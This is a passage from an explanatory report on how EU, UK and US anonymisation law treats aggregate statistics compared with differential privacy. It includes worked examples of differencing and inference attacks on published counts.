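A low ε for one contribution can still allow a successful attack on someone who contributes repeatedly. The table shows the most contributors an attack could detect at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes ten separate releases that each give the attacker as much evidence as the guarantee allows.

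| Guarantee | One release | Ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder, one upload per release (ε = 1) | 0.27% | 49% |
| Gboard's new English model, one training run per release (ρ = 0.215) | 0.7% | 15% |
| Urania's strictest setting, one conversation per release (ε = 5) | 15% | over 99% |

DeSIA, the attack on census tables, caught 14% of its targets at this false positive rate. The Recorder and Gboard guarantees rule out an attack that strong on a single release, but not across ten releases. Urania's strictest setting falls just short of ruling it out on a single release, and that setting already loses most of the topics. Apple's 2017 allowance of 16 a day was too large to rule out such an attack by itself, so its users depended heavily on Apple keeping their reports unlinked.

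Google would need about 3.2 times as much noise in each Gboard training run to keep ten runs within the privacy limit that now applies to one. Keeping the same accuracy would then take about 3.2 times as many phones per round. Each phone would therefore take part more often, which would require somewhat more noise again. This may be feasible for English, but European Portuguese had too few phones for a strong guarantee even in one run.

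## How anonymisation law treats aggregates

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person, so anonymous data falls outside it. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining de-identification*, a company that holds anonymous data needs no legal basis for using it, can keep it indefinitely, and doesn't have to grant requests to see or delete it. If a table of counts is anonymous, its publisher can keep it even after everyone counted in it has closed their accounts.

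If the table is personal data, those duties apply, and carrying them out can cause a leak. If a contributor asks the company to erase their data and the company republishes the table without it, anyone who kept the old table can subtract the new one from it.

EU regulators now accept that a table of aggregate data can also be personal data. Recital 162 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law, instead describes the result of statistical processing as "not personal data, but aggregate data".

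### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under Recital 26, data is anonymous if neither its holder nor anybody else could identify the people it describes by means they are reasonably likely to use. Whether they are reasonably likely to use a given means depends on the cost, the time required and the available technology. The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero, so an attack that works only in theory doesn't make data personal.

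A French case shows how a regulator applies this test to detailed records. In May 2026 the country's data protection authority, CNIL, fined a subsidiary of the health data company IQVIA €5 million. The subsidiary ran two databases with records from about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. IQVIA argued that data protection law didn't apply because the records were anonymous. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), its sanctions committee disagreed because the databases gave each patient a unique code, which let users follow their care over time, and included details such as their year of birth, sex and prescriptions. Somebody could combine these details with public information to work out who a patient was.

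CNIL fined IQVIA mainly for breaking the conditions on which it had authorised the databases, including those on security and informing patients. IQVIA held a record for each patient, so the decision is a poor guide to how CNIL would treat a table of counts.

### The same data, anonymous for one holder and personal for another

IQVIA based its argument on *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told these people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

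According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court held that a personal opinion is always information about the person who holds it, but that coded data isn't always personal data for a recipient. The SRB still had to tell people about the recipient, because that duty applied when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

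By the same reasoning, a company's aggregate table may be anonymous to a stranger but personal data to somebody who knows the people in it. The company must follow the GDPR for the raw records it keeps, even if the table is anonymous.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the new text, data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that national governments in the Council of the EU voted in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. Their position does add wording on coded data and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Under a September draft that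 Tar (2026) describes in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, coded data would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual.

None of this is law yet. The Council can't start negotiating with the European Parliament until the Parliament agrees its own position. On November 17, the page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned. The dispute is mostly about coded records, so the outcome may make little difference to tables of counts.

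### The engineers' salaries

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how to apply the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until October 30, 2026, and the EDPB has not published a final version. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace a 2014 opinion.

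The draft has three criteria.

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of attributes in the data belongs to only one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to information about the same person in another dataset.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about one identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests, unless the conclusion would also follow from general knowledge or from data about the wider population.

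Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the publisher has to investigate further before deciding. The first two mainly concern individual records, so the third matters most for aggregates.

Under paragraph 17 of the draft, a total that seems to describe only a group may still relate to an individual if some technique could extract information about that individual from it. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form the Product Engineering team, whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone with both the published total and the report can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

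550,000 − 480,000 = 70,000

If the internal report is public, the published total fails the third criterion for everyone. If only some managers can see the report, and nobody else can get the information another way, the total fails only for those managers. A rule requiring at least five people per total would not have prevented this, because each figure is already a sum of at least five salaries.

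In another example, a line manager receives the results of a staff survey as counts. Everyone on the team took part, and nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5. The manager now knows, without subtracting anything, that every team member is critical of the culture. If one person had not taken part, the manager could only have guessed that person's view from the others' answers.

The EDPB also mentions attacks on large sets of statistics, on query systems and on AI models. It counts membership inference as a possible failure of anonymisation. In its example, someone works out that a dataset about a rowing club's members includes Alex's data, and so learns that Alex belongs to the club.

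### With and without John Smith

The third criterion requires a way to tell whether a conclusion about someone came from their own data. The EDPB prefers tracing how the attacker reached the conclusion. If that isn't possible, it suggests the leave-one-out comparison, which a footnote sets out in almost the same notation as differential privacy.

Let D be the original data and A the process that turns it into an aggregate. Let D′ be D without the records of one man, John Smith. If an inference about him works the same way from A(D) and A(D′), it comes from data about the population at large. If it works only from A(D), the aggregate relates to him.

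Differential privacy compares the same two outputs but is a much stricter test, because it has to hold for every possible dataset, person and output, while the footnote concerns one dataset, one person and one inference that somebody has already thought of.

However, differential privacy uses a number, epsilon, to limit how much the two outputs may differ, and the EDPB doesn't set one. Taken literally, "in the same way" would require an epsilon of 0, which makes any output useless. A second footnote is more lenient and requires a significant change in what somebody believes about the person, enough that "an action could turn" on it.

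That could allow very different values of epsilon. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer smokes. After seeing a differentially private table that includes the customer's data, it could raise its estimate to at most 23% if epsilon is 1, 69% if epsilon is 3, and 94% if epsilon is 5. An insurer might charge more at 69%, but an employer might want to be nearly certain before dismissing someone. A regulator would have to decide which of these actions matters before choosing an epsilon.

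The comparison also requires the original records. If the publisher has deleted them, the EDPB lets it argue instead that someone could have reached the same conclusion from general knowledge.

### One person is enough

Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Otherwise, the publisher has to treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the risky part separately. An attack can therefore count as successful even if it exposes only one person.

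This rules out judging a release by an attack's average performance. DeSIA, the attack on small census tables, had a mediocre average score but identified some people with near certainty. If an attacker with the information DeSIA needs is reasonably likely to exist, tables like those would not count as anonymous.

The attacker also has to know which guesses to trust. The EDPB gives the example of an attacker who estimates the salary of every employee in a large organisation. The method works well for only one employee, and the attacker can't tell which one. The estimates don't violate the third criterion, because the attacker couldn't use them to treat anyone differently.

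### Which attackers count

The EDPB's list of people who might try to identify someone includes neighbours, friends, colleagues, rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. A publisher doesn't have to consider all of them every time, but it must consider anyone likely to receive the data. A table also becomes personal data for its holder if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it.

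The EDPB warns publishers against relying on the common argument that nobody would bother to attack their data, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. It does allow publishers to weigh the information's value to an attacker against the effort of getting it, as Anthropic did when it considered planted conversations.

The EDPB says that most known attack techniques are becoming more accessible and need limited resources, and that attackers can rent the computing power for the more demanding attacks on aggregates. It expects AI agents to make attacks easier still. The remaining obstacle is often getting the extra information an attack requires, such as a target's age or medical history.

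A publisher may also ask recipients to sign a contract promising not to identify anyone, but the EDPB gives this limited weight. If a law effectively prevents somebody from using a method of identifying people, the publisher can usually ignore that method. A contract doesn't count as such a law, because the parties can change or disregard it. It can supplement technical protection but not replace it.

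Anonymous data may become identifiable as techniques improve and more information becomes available, so the EDPB calls it good practice to reassess the risk of re-identification periodically. If the risk is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again and the GDPR applies to it. Reassessment helps when a company keeps a table on its own servers, but nobody can recall a table that thousands of people have downloaded. In a learning loop, the company itself also adds to the available information by regularly publishing new tables.

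### The motivated intruder

The UK kept the GDPR's basic test after leaving the EU. Guidance from its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests imagining a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder starts with no prior knowledge but is reasonably competent, and can search the internet, use libraries and public records, and ask people questions. They don't have specialist skills such as hacking or commit crimes to get information.

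This is easier to test than a list that runs from neighbours to intelligence agencies, because a publisher can hire someone to play the intruder. Anthropic's outside audit by Imperial College London was similar, though its testers were experts in privacy attacks.

The drawback of assuming an intruder who starts with no prior knowledge is that the most dangerous attackers on aggregates usually have some. The attack on the 2010 census tables was far more reliable for somebody who already knew an unusual resident's address and age than for somebody working from a commercial list, who is more like the assumed intruder. Under the UK guidance, publishers should therefore also consider people with personal knowledge, such as relatives and colleagues.

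### HIPAA and California

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its rules depend on who holds the data and where. For example, 13 U.S.C. § 9 binds the Census Bureau, while the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health providers and insurers. HIPAA gives them two ways to take data outside the scope of its privacy rule, both of which Rijo describes.

The first, safe harbour, is a checklist. The organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses and full-face photographs. It removes every part of a date except the year and puts everyone over 89 in a single age group. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could use what remains to identify a person. A rural clinic with the only local case of a rare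 disease would fail that last condition.

In the second method, expert determination, a qualified statistician documents that the risk of identification is very small. This costs more but lets the organisation keep more detail.

The checklist fits aggregates poorly. On a literal reading, a table of monthly hospital admissions might fail it because a month is more precise than a year, even if each count covers thousands of people. Two annual totals that differ by a single patient could pass, as long as the hospital didn't know what the difference revealed. An expert could consider earlier releases or insist on differential privacy, but the rule requires neither.

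California's consumer privacy law doesn't count "aggregate consumer information" as personal information. It defines the term as information about a group or category of consumers, with individual identities removed, that nobody can reasonably link to a particular consumer or household.

In California, a business that holds individual records with the identities removed must also take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from linking them to a person, promise publicly not to try to identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions. The definition of aggregate information includes none of these duties, so the law requires less of a company that publishes counts. That makes sense for large, unrelated totals, but whether a series of overlapping counts meets the definition depends on how a court or regulator interprets its word "reasonably".

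### A monthly table for an employer

Suppose a company sells employers a wellbeing chatbot for their staff. Every month it gives each employer a table showing how many members of each team asked about managing a long-term illness. The table leaves out teams with fewer than ten members. One team's figures look like this.

| Month | Team members | Asked about a long-term illness |
|---|---|---|
| March | 12 | 3 |
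| April | 13 | 4 |
| May | 12 | 3 |

Dana joined the team in April and was on leave throughout May. Her manager starts by assuming a 25% chance that she asked about an illness, the same as for anyone else on the team. Suppose each of the other members has a 2% chance of starting or stopping such questions from one month to the next. The chance that Dana asked about an illness is then about 65% after the April table and about 96% after the May table, because the count fell back while she was away.

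Under the EDPB's draft, the March table is probably anonymous for the manager, who cannot tell which three people asked. With the April and May tables and the personnel records, the manager can draw a conclusion about Dana's health. That conclusion depends on Dana's own data, since leaving her out would have reduced April's count to 3. The tables are then personal data for the employer, and also for the chatbot company, because it gives them to someone who can identify Dana. Health data has extra protection under the GDPR, so the company would also need one of the law's special exemptions. A promise from the employer not to identify anyone would not be enough.

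If the company published the tables on its website instead, a motivated intruder could perhaps find Dana's starting date on a professional networking site and reach 65%. They would be less likely to learn when she was on leave. So the intruder might fail, but her manager could download the same tables and would succeed.

In California, the company could point out that it removed all identities and published only group totals. Dana could reply that her employer can easily link the May figure to her. HIPAA would usually not apply unless a health provider or insurer supplied the chatbot. If it did, the monthly figures might rule out the checklist, and the outcome would then depend on whether the expert assessed the tables in combination.

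Differential privacy gives a more definite answer. Suppose the company protects each person's contribution to a month's count with an epsilon of 0.5. Dana's data is only in the April count, so all three tables together could raise her manager's estimate from 25% to at most about 35%. But the noise would typically change the count by about 2, so the published count would be useless when the true count is 3 or 4. The company would have to combine teams, perhaps reporting one figure for the whole workforce. Even then, none of these laws states whether a rise from 25% to 35% is acceptable.

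### Where law and mathematics disagree

K-anonymity makes records less detailed until each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The 2014 EU opinion accepted that this removes the risk of singling somebody out, but was less sure about differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim (2020), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, defined singling out mathematically and proved that differential privacy prevents it, while k-anonymity does not always do so.

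In their definition, an attacker sees the published data and tries to write a description that matches exactly one person in the original dataset. Sometimes this works by luck. In a dataset of 365 people, the description "born on April 30" matches exactly one person about 37% of the time. The attack therefore counts only if the description is so specific that someone who hadn't seen the published data would almost never find a match.

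K-anonymity can fail this test. Suppose it produces a group of five people who share a narrow range of ages, two villages and an unusual pair of illnesses. The description of the group is already very specific. The attacker adds an arbitrary condition that each person has a one in five chance of meeting, such as having a birthday on certain days. The chance that exactly one of the five meets it is

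5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

Nobody could have written that description without the published data. The attacker doesn't learn the person's name, but the GDPR mentions singling out as a means of identification.

Cohen and Nissim also found that a single exact count passes their test, but several counts together can fail it. If one count shows that exactly one person was born on April 30, a second count of left-handed people born that day must be 0 or 1, so it reveals whether that person is left-handed. Each further count of this kind makes the description more specific. A company could therefore check every table separately, find each one safe, and still publish a set that singles somebody out. Differential privacy prevents this kind of singling out if the total epsilon across all the releases stays small.

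The proof doesn't bind regulators, and Cohen and Nissim treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity under the GDPR. The EDPB's draft partly addresses the problem with a warning about combining aggregates. But its first criterion requires only that no combination of attributes in the data be unique, which k-anonymity ensures by design, so a publisher would have to catch the attack under the third criterion.

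The law can also be more lenient than differential privacy, sometimes with good reason. The attack on half-hourly electricity totals requires the meter readings of every household. If a regulator finds that nobody is reasonably likely to have them, the totals can be legally anonymous even though they have no finite epsilon. Requiring noise in that case would make the figures less accurate to prevent an attack that perhaps nobody could carry out.

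In other cases the law may be stricter. A company can have a valid proof for an epsilon of 10 and still expose somebody, so the proof alone doesn't make its data anonymous. Even data released with a small epsilon may not be anonymous. If a manager is already 90% sure that an employee is ill, a release with an epsilon of 1 could raise this to 96%, which might be enough to make the manager act.

A table that passes the legal test can fail it later if someone else leaks a staff list or publishes a related table. A differential privacy guarantee already allows for an attacker who has that information, so its epsilon changes only when the company uses the same people's data again.
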